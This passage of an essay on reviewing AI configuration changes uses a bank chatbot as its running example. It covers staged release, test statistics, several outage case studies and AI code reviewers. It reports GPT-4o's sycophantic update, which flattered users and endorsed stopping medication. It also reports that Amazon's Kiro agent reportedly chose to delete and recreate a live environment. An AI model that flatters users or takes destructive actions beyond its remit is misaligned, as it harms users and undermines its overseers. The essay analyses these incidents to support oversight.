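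This makes FIGG's original plan to use another of its own offices look a little better. With engineers who knew concrete trusses and ten weeks for the review, that office might have checked the joint that Louis Berger skipped. But it might also have trusted a colleague's model, or kept quiet about an error that would cost the company money, so Florida had good reason to insist on a separate firm. Louis Berger was a separate firm, but it lacked the qualifications and had too little time, and the state accepted its certificate as though the review had met all three requirements.

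The bank can't afford an outsider for most of its edits, but a colleague whose pay and promotion don't depend on the author is a reasonable substitute. The bank should save the outsider for changes like Wednesday's, where a lot of money is at risk and several people at the bank have publicly said they want the higher limit. The risk committee, not the product manager, should agree on the outsider's scope and fee with her, and she should be able to ask the committee for more time if she runs out.

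## Tests and staged release as a substitute for understanding

The bank won't have an outsider or an available expert to review most of its edits. An engineer there might suggest replacing expert approval with measurement, so that nobody would have to understand the edits. The bank would run each edit through its evaluation suite, release it to a few customers, watch what happens, and roll it back if anything gets worse.

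There is a strong case for using tests and staged release as a substitute for understanding. Tests can show what the assistant does even if nobody can explain why. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Even specialists are poor at predicting a prompt's effects by reading it, and DORA found no evidence that outside approval lowers failure rates. Releasing a change to a few customers first also limits the damage from a fault that reviewers miss, which an expert's approval can't do. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and an edit spoils 2% of them. A full release would spoil 200 conversations a day, while a release to 5% of customers would spoil 10.

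### From the test suite to automatic rollback

Suppose an engineer at the bank starts with a regression test of Monday's line, "Keep answers short". He runs the old and new configurations on the same 300 questions and compares the answers one by one, because the totals alone could mislead him. If the old configuration gets 285 right and the new one 284, the new one may still have failed nine questions that the old one got right and passed eight that the old one got wrong. If all nine are about transfers that customers can't reverse, the bank should not release the line.

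If several edits are going out together and the score falls, the engineer runs ablations, removing one edit at a time from the complete new configuration. If the score recovers when an edit is removed, that edit was contributing to the problem. If two edits independently cause the same fault, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the engineer has to remove edits in pairs.

The next step is an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or the new configuration over the same period. Without random assignment, the bank might give the new line to phone app users and the old prompt to website users, and be unable to tell whether the line or the type of customer made the difference. The engineer should decide beforehand what to measure and when to stop. If he checks the results ten times at even intervals and stops at the first difference that passes the usual 5% significance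 test, he has about a 19% chance of finding a difference when there is none.

A soak period is a wait before the release widens, to allow time for slower harms to appear. A customer who wrongly believes she can reverse a transfer won't complain until she tries. The bank might keep the line at 5% of customers for a week before going to 25%.

During a staged release, software can watch the measurements and automatically restore the old configuration if one crosses a threshold. The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose 10% of customers normally ask for a human, and the software rolls back if more than 15% do so in any hour. If 5% of customers get the new configuration, it handles about 20 conversations an hour, so four requests for a human trigger a rollback. Even if the edit hasn't changed how often customers ask for a human, this will happen by chance in about 13% of hours, or roughly three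 times a day. If the software used a whole day's conversations instead, false alarms would be rare, but a bad edit could run for a day before the software reacted.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it should have disagreed with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. Other versions might have given some of the same answers, since sycophancy was a problem before and after this update.

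The update combined several changes to the model's training that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The configuration may also have contributed. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

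OpenAI had used most of the methods that the bank's engineer proposes. Its evaluation suites generally gave good results, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff had also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for a while and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy.

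OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, despite the unease of a few experts, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from early use. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would not have helped. The test measured ratings, preferences and usage, which reflect whether people like an answer, and people often like flattery. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have been more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The training had also used thumbs-up ratings, so it had the same weakness as the test.

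OpenAI promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. The promise is sensible but hard to keep. OpenAI does not say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they doubt half of all launches, managers will soon find reasons to override them. Three months later, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release, and noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

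A company can also respond to an expert's unease by writing a new test. A manager could ask the uneasy tester for five conversations that bothered her, have someone write 100 more like them, and run the old and new versions on the whole set. OpenAI could have built on the datasets researchers had already published for measuring sycophancy. The tester wouldn't have needed to identify the fault correctly. Some of OpenAI's testers were worried about tone, and examining it closely might well have led to the flattery.

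### How many tests are enough

A team that measures the right thing still needs enough data. Suppose an assistant completes 70% of its tasks, and the team wants to notice if an edit lowers this to 67%. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the chosen size. The normal distribution turns these two requirements into the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. If each version gets its own randomly chosen tasks, the number of tasks per version is:

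*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ (0.70 − 0.67)² ≈ 3,760

With 300 tasks per version, the team would detect this fall only about 12% of the time. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fall's size, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because only those where the two versions get different results affect the comparison. About 870 tasks are enough to detect a three-point fall if 6.5% of tasks go from right to wrong and 3.5% go from wrong to right. If 11.5% get worse and 8.5% get better, detecting the same fall takes about 1,740. Randomness in a language model's answers also changes some results, so using the same tasks helps less than it would with ordinary software.

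These numbers make one of the bank's rules hard to enforce. The bank's assistant scores 95%, and the bank was willing to pre-approve rewordings that lower the score by no more than one percentage point. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes more than 8,000 questions per version without pairing. With 300 questions, the bank will pass many edits that break the rule and reject some that don't.

Rare failures are harder still. Suppose a tester tries 300 times to make the assistant reveal another customer's balance, and it never does. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the trials leave plausible:

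*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 clean trials, the bank can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below 1%, which could mean up to 100 leaks a day at 10,000 conversations a day. It needs about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. The trials also have to resemble what customers do, since 30,000 polite questions about fees would not show how the system responds to customers who ask for someone else's balance.

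A staged release can miss rare failures. At 5% of customers, the new configuration gets 500 conversations a day, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations will happen about once every 20 days. A week at this stage has only about a 30% chance of including one, and somebody would have to notice it. After the full release, it would happen about once a day.

Someone who understands the system can find a rare fault with far fewer tests. Suppose the leak occurs only when customers ask about joint accounts, which happens in one conversation in 200, and then only in one of every 50 such conversations, or 1 in 10,000 overall. A tester who knows nothing about the system needs 30,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the leak. An engineer who remembers that joint accounts have always caused trouble needs about 150 questions about them for the same chance.

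### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Companies also use validators, programs that check a configuration file before release. A validator checked the faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024, but the update still crashed 8.5 million computers.

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers, and the company regularly sends it small configuration files that describe new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces a Windows crash to a mismatch. The definition for one type of file listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In earlier files, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. When a new entry required a specific match in that field, the program tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

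The validator passed the file because it was written on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 values. The automated tests for this type of file had used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March and four releases in March and April had gone well. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives this record and trust in the validator as the company's reasons for releasing the file. None of those tests or releases involved a file with a specific match in the 21st field.

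CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it sent these configuration files to all its customers at once. Releasing the file to a few hundred computers first would almost certainly have exposed the fault within minutes, without anyone knowing how many fields there were. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix the computers that had already crashed, and the number of Windows machines online didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July. The company now tests each new entry before release and sends it to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step that it calls bake-in time.

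Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. It uses a machine-learning model to classify visitors as people or bots. The model depends on a file of features, the visitor traits it uses, which a database query regenerates every five minutes. Cloudflare sent each new file to its whole network at once so that it could react quickly to new bots. That morning, its engineers changed some database permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The file, which normally held about 60 features, exceeded the program's limit of 200, and the program failed. According to Cloudflare (2025), this was its worst outage since 2019.

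Nobody reviewed the faulty file, because a program had produced it. The permissions change was a reasonable security improvement, and its reviewer could not have predicted the outage without knowing that a query elsewhere relied on seeing only one of two databases.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers, but engineers did not get a good file onto the network until 14:30. They had been applying the permissions change to the database gradually, so for a while some of the new files were good and others bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This looked like an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page coincidentally went down too. Releasing the database change gradually had made the failure harder to diagnose, while the bad files it produced still went to the whole network. Automatically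 restoring the last good file would probably have ended the outage much sooner, because it would not have required a diagnosis.

The same file caused no errors for customers still using an older version of Cloudflare's software, but it made that version give every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that block bots would have turned away many real people as a result. Monitoring that counted only errors would have missed this problem.

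Cloudflare has since built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually, watches the network's health and reverses bad changes automatically. If a program can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. The company believes the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. For some services, it releases changes to customers on its free plan first. This protects paying customers, but a fault in a feature that only large companies use could pass the first stage unnoticed.

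### The outages of November 2026

In the week from 12 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the FAA, the payroll company Workday, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Many people blamed security patches that companies had rushed out after AI models found large numbers of flaws. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to both the banking and NSA outages. But *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), which covers what was known by 18 November, found explicit reports of patching work behind only the NSA's outage. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises.

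Microsoft (2026) attributes its outage to a dormant defect in Windows, in a configuration that only its email service used. The defect caused trouble when three conditions coincided: some servers were down for planned maintenance, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, the change containing the defect had begun to roll out in July and had run for more than three months without problems. Load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores.

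Few companies would plan a soak period of three months, yet this one didn't expose the defect. A soak period helps only if the conditions that trigger a fault occur during it. If the bank tests its new model in a quiet February, it won't learn how the assistant performs on the last working day before Christmas.

Rollback was slow as well. Engineers had to take each affected server out of service, restart it, apply a patch, restart it again and return it to use. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive, and the disruption lasted nearly 24 hours.

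CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that some NSA systems did not come back up as expected after engineers patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. On 21 October, the NSA and two other agencies had told organisations to install the patches immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. If the NSA had first tested the patches on a few machines for a week, its other machines would have stayed open to attack during that time. A company can wait as long as it likes to shorten a chatbot's answers, but a soak period for a security patch leaves systems vulnerable for longer.

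Two of the other failures show how safeguards can fail. Roda explains in *When nobody checks the work* that the FAA's trouble began during routine maintenance, when a router flooded others with traffic. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network, so it had no independent backup. According to reports Hochstein collected, services at Workday's disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left their data inconsistent. Restoring an earlier configuration does not by itself repair data that a faulty one has altered.

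### When tests can replace understanding

An approver can rely on measurement when a fault would be frequent, visible and easy to reverse. She needs help from someone who understands the change when any of these conditions fails:

| Kind of harm | Example at the bank | What tests and a staged release achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, visible and reversible | More customers ask for a human | The bank notices within days and restores the old prompt |
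| Rare | The assistant reveals another customer's balance once in 10,000 conversations | The bank probably finds nothing, unless somebody knows where to look |
| Delayed | Customers learn weeks later that they can't reverse a transfer | The soak period ends before the complaints arrive |
| Unmeasured | The assistant agrees with customers' bad financial ideas | Satisfaction scores may go up |
| Irreversible | The assistant pays a refund to a fraudster | Fewer refunds go out, but the money is gone |

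Many prompt edits belong in the first row. If the bank rewords a greeting or changes the order in which the assistant asks for details, the product manager can approve the edit on the test and staged release results alone, which may be better evidence than any expert's opinion.

Wednesday's refund limit is different, although it is the easiest of the three edits to understand. If the bank gives the $500 limit to 5% of customers for a week, it will probably see little extra fraud, because dishonest people haven't heard about the limit yet. The full release spreads the news, so the trial misses the fraud the bank most needs to measure. The fraud analyst would know this from experience and might suggest capping the assistant's total daily payouts, which limits the loss even if his forecast is wrong.

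The bank can switch back from Friday's new model only until the vendor withdraws the old one, so it should start comparing the two well before that date.

Monday's line belongs in several rows. The bank will quickly find out whether customers like shorter answers, but a test suite won't show whether the assistant still corrects false beliefs unless it includes questions that rest on them. Anthropic's length limits passed testing because of a similar gap.

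Before each release, the bank could ask a specialist to name the worst result that its measurements would miss. For "Keep answers short", the specialist might describe a customer who sends $4,000 to the wrong account because the assistant never told her that she couldn't get it back. Her complaint would go to the payments department a month later, and nobody there would connect it with a three-word edit to a prompt.

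## AI reviewers and changes written by AI

If the bank has no specialist to ask, its product manager might ask a language model to name the worst result that the tests would miss. The engineer may already have used a model to write the edit. The bank could also let an AI reviewer approve small edits with no person involved. These arrangements differ in who understands the change and who answers for it:

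| Arrangement | Who may understand the change | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews an AI's change | Perhaps nobody, if the engineer only described the result he wanted and the reviewer skims | The engineer who submitted it and the approver |
| An AI advises a human approver | The approver, if she checks the advice | The approver |
| An AI approves alone | Perhaps no person | Whoever decided that such changes need no human approval |

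When an engineer writes a line himself, a reviewer can ask him why he chose a particular word. If a coding agent wrote the line, the engineer may know only what he asked the agent to do. The agent can give a reason, but it can't lose its licence, as the engineers of the Hyatt walkways did. The bank should therefore record the name of the person who let the AI approve a class of changes.

### More changes for each reviewer

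He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Their data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work. AI may not explain the whole rise, and the researchers' main estimate of its effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

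The company's number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. When the load doubles and the number of comments stays the same, reviewers are probably reading less carefully, although a silent approval can also follow a careful reading of a sound change.

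The usual signs of quality changed little. The merge rate declined from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that such measures miss many defects.

The revert rate can also stay flat while review gets worse. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 60 are faulty, and reviewers catch half of the faulty ones. The other 30 go live, about 3% of all changes. A year later the company makes 3,000 changes a month, of which 120 are faulty because AI tools make fewer mistakes, but the overloaded reviewers catch only a quarter of them. Now 90 faulty changes go live, again about 3%. If engineers undo the same proportion of faulty changes as before, the revert rate doesn't change, even though review is half as effective and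 three times as many faults reach customers.

Engineers also revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault and trace it to that change, and they often write a fix instead. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

Public projects seem to review AI-written changes less than He's company did. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. At He's company, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review, once the researchers controlled for author, month and size. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a typical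 gap in review of about 8 percentage points between AI-written and other changes in AI developers' open repositories. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few highly active people may account for it.

A contributor's unfamiliarity with the code does not always bring more scrutiny either. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that reviewers approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. For changes written without AI, contributors with little ownership waited longer than core members. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, but in some cases neither the author nor the approver can have known the code well.

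### Two disputes at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services tool that shows customers their cloud spending stopped working in one region. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

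Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It calls the disruption extremely limited and says no customer inquired about it. The newspaper also reported a second incident, which Amazon says did not affect Amazon Web Services. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

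Both accounts of the December interruption could be true. An agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and overly broad permissions may have allowed it to. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions, but permissions that broad would have been a fault whoever used them. Afterwards, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems. A reviewer who knew nothing about language models could have asked why an agent needed permission to delete a live environment.

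The other dispute followed outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. The 5 March outage reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other causes. It also reported a new rule that senior engineers had to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

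Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both the claim that it did and Amazon's denial, but The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* present the requirements as fact. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a newspaper saw two versions of the briefing, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Whoever deleted it may have been hiding a cause or correcting a mistake.

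NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a different measure under which, for 90 days, engineers would need two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. Such a rule depends on what a change affects, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. The Financial Times and Amazon may have been describing the same tightening in different ways, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

Amazon says that only one of the March incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A rule for AI-written code would not have covered this. A reviewer who asked for the engineer's source and opened the wiki page might have noticed that it was out of date.

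*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon revised its engineering guidelines in November 2026 to put results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. That may help, because engineers who think their employer wants them to use AI have less reason to question the AI's advice.

### What AI reviewers find

After Anthropic's engineers found the caching bug in Claude Code, they gave the faulty pull requests to two versions of the company's AI reviewer. When given the code repositories needed for full context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic then began adding support for extra repositories to its review tool. The test covered only this bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and not the length limits in Claude Code's prompt. The company did not report how many false alarms either model raised.

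Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, ran a much larger test. They took 1,000 past bugs from 98 open-source projects and showed AI reviewers the change that had introduced each one, without mentioning that it contained a bug. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, identified the bug in its top five comments 47.7% of the time. Opus 5, released in July, did so 71.9% of the time.

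An approver has to read more comments to get most of this gain. Opus 5 wrote about six per change, and Opus 4.6 about two. Someone who read only the top comment would have learned of the bug 36% of the time with Opus 4.6 and 42% with Opus 5. The extra comments may be correct, since a change can have several faults, but the benchmark does not count false alarms. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) did count them, and found that adding AI reviewers caught more important bugs but also raised more false alarms. Filtering out false alarms could also remove real bugs.

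The AI reviewers did worse on private code from a large company, with detection falling by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Similarly, the diff for the bank's refund edit doesn't show the edit's effect on the fraud model. Yang and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to configuration-heavy code. To judge "Keep answers short", an AI reviewer would have to run tests, as a human specialist would.

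### Whether people still look

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. Half of the bugs in the benchmark were ones that human reviewers had caught before release, and half were ones they had missed. People therefore score 50% by construction. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs they had missed, so the combined figure is:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

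This assumes that people who read an AI's comments still catch everything they would have caught without them. If they rely on the AI completely, the total falls to Opus 5's own 71.9%.

Automation bias could make reviewers less likely to look for problems that the AI didn't flag. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one developer worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". That is one person's opinion, but a controlled study with expert developers, summarised by Yang and colleagues, gives it some support. AI-generated reviews redirected the experts' attention. The experts found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

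Developers may prefer the arrangement that makes this more likely. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, which compared AI reviews shown at the start with AI help given on request. Developers generally preferred the AI review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The bank could ask reviewers to write down their own concerns before its software shows them the AI's comments. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record of what each person noticed without the AI.

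### When an AI approves alone

The Claude Code team lets AI review replace human review for some changes. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) is a conversation with two team members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. An AI tool reviews every pull request. A code owner also reviews critical changes to the product's core by hand, and the system prompt's code owner must approve edits to it. In the product's outer layers, the team increasingly relies on AI review alone.

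The team took more than six months to reach this point. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped reviewing certain files once the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there", in Wu's words. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to an evaluation set for the AI reviewer.

The team sensibly compared the AI reviewer with human reviewers before relying on it to replace them. But the "100%" can cover only issues that somebody found. If the AI reviewer caught all 30 known issues in a group of files, it could still be missing up to about 10% of similar issues. Once people stop reading those files, the team will learn of further misses mainly from incidents. The team could have a person read a random 5% of the changes the AI approves.

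The bank could use a similar rule for the prompt rewordings that its experts approve as a class in advance. The rule would be harder to justify for "Keep answers short". Wu said that even her team, with its large sets of evaluations, isn't completely confident that a change to the system prompt improves the output.

### Do AI explanations help an approver understand?

Suppose the product manager gives a model access to the bank's code and documents and asks it to explain Wednesday's refund edit. It might point out the fraud model's $50 ceiling, which nobody had mentioned to her. She can ask it basic questions without taking up a colleague's time, and she can phone the fraud team to confirm the answer. She would then understand the edit better than she could have from the diff.

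An approver might get as clear an explanation of a faulty edit as of a correct one. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers accepted misleading descriptions of a change, and an approver who reads such a review may believe the mistake more firmly. A reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) therefore examines both whether a model's verdict is correct and whether its stated reasons reflect the actual fault.

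There is little evidence that explanations only make reviewers more confident. In the controlled study, AI reviews did not raise the experts' confidence. But those experts could judge the code for themselves, and reviewers who can't may be easier to persuade.

An explanation is most useful when it gives the approver something to check, such as a document or a test result, or a question to ask the fraud team. To test whether she understands the explanation, a colleague could ask her to close it and say what the assistant will do with a $480 claim from an account opened yesterday. If she can only repeat the explanation, she should sign only that she read it, and someone else should check the change and sign that they did.

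### Errors that related models share

A bank that distrusts one AI reviewer could run several, but they may all make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw. Some of those agents were assigned to argue against such findings. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

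Related models don't share every error. Opus 4.7, for example, found a bug that Opus 4.6 missed. Extra reviewers can also be worth having. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, using several agents improved detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, but prompting one agent to explore more widely improved it by up to 5.8% at only 1.1 times the cost.

The risk is probably greatest when the same model writes and reviews a change, because it may misread the engineer's request in the same way both times. A model from another vendor should help somewhat, although vendors train their models on much of the same text. A different kind of checker may help more. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an Amazon technique that combines AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to check software. Amazon says the technique finds rare bugs that the most advanced models miss, but this is Amazon's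 claim about its own work.

Logic can check only precisely stated requirements, such as "No refund exceeds $500." Nobody can write an equally exact rule requiring an answer to be short without being misleading. For a prompt, the bank gets a more independent check by running the new configuration on its test questions, provided a related model doesn't also grade the answers.

### Measuring what the AI adds

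The bank can test whether AI help improves its approvals. It could take 40 old edits, plant a fault in 20 of them and give all 40 to ten reviewers. For each edit, five reviewers would see the AI's comments and five would not, and each reviewer would get comments on 20 of the edits. The AI reviewer would also judge all 40 alone. Any faults planted in prompts should be ones whose harm the bank has already measured, so that there is a right answer.

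With these numbers, people review faulty edits 100 times with help and 100 times without. Suppose the AI flags the fault in 14 of the 20 faulty edits and misses it in six. In the table, the AI's single verdict on each edit counts five times, to match the five reviewers:

| Who reviews | Faults caught where the AI flags them (of 70) | Faults caught where the AI misses them (of 30) | All faults caught (of 100) | Sound edits refused (of 100) |
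|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 37 | 13 | 50 | 5 |
| People with AI | 66 | 6 | 72 | 10 |
| AI alone | 70 | 0 | 70 | 25 |

In this invented example, AI help raises the reviewers' catch rate from 50% to 72%. But it also makes them worse at finding the faults that the AI misses, of which they catch 6 with its help and 13 without. If they had stayed as alert as before, they would have caught 79 faults. With AI help, the reviewers catch only two more faults than the AI does alone, and they contribute mainly by rejecting its false alarms. An average catch rate for reviewers with AI help would not show this.

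Six edits are too few for a firm conclusion about the faults the AI misses, so the bank should plant more. It should also mix the planted edits into ordinary work, because people read more carefully when they know they are being tested. Its release software should block those edits from going live.

The AI reviewer has its own configuration, and changing its model version or system prompt can affect which faults it finds. Yang and colleagues found that some model upgrades improved detection overall but caused regressions, in one case on 8.9% of the tasks. The bank should therefore rerun the reviewer on the planted faults with any new model or prompt before adopting it. A person should approve those changes, even if the AI reviewer is allowed to approve similar edits to the customer assistant.
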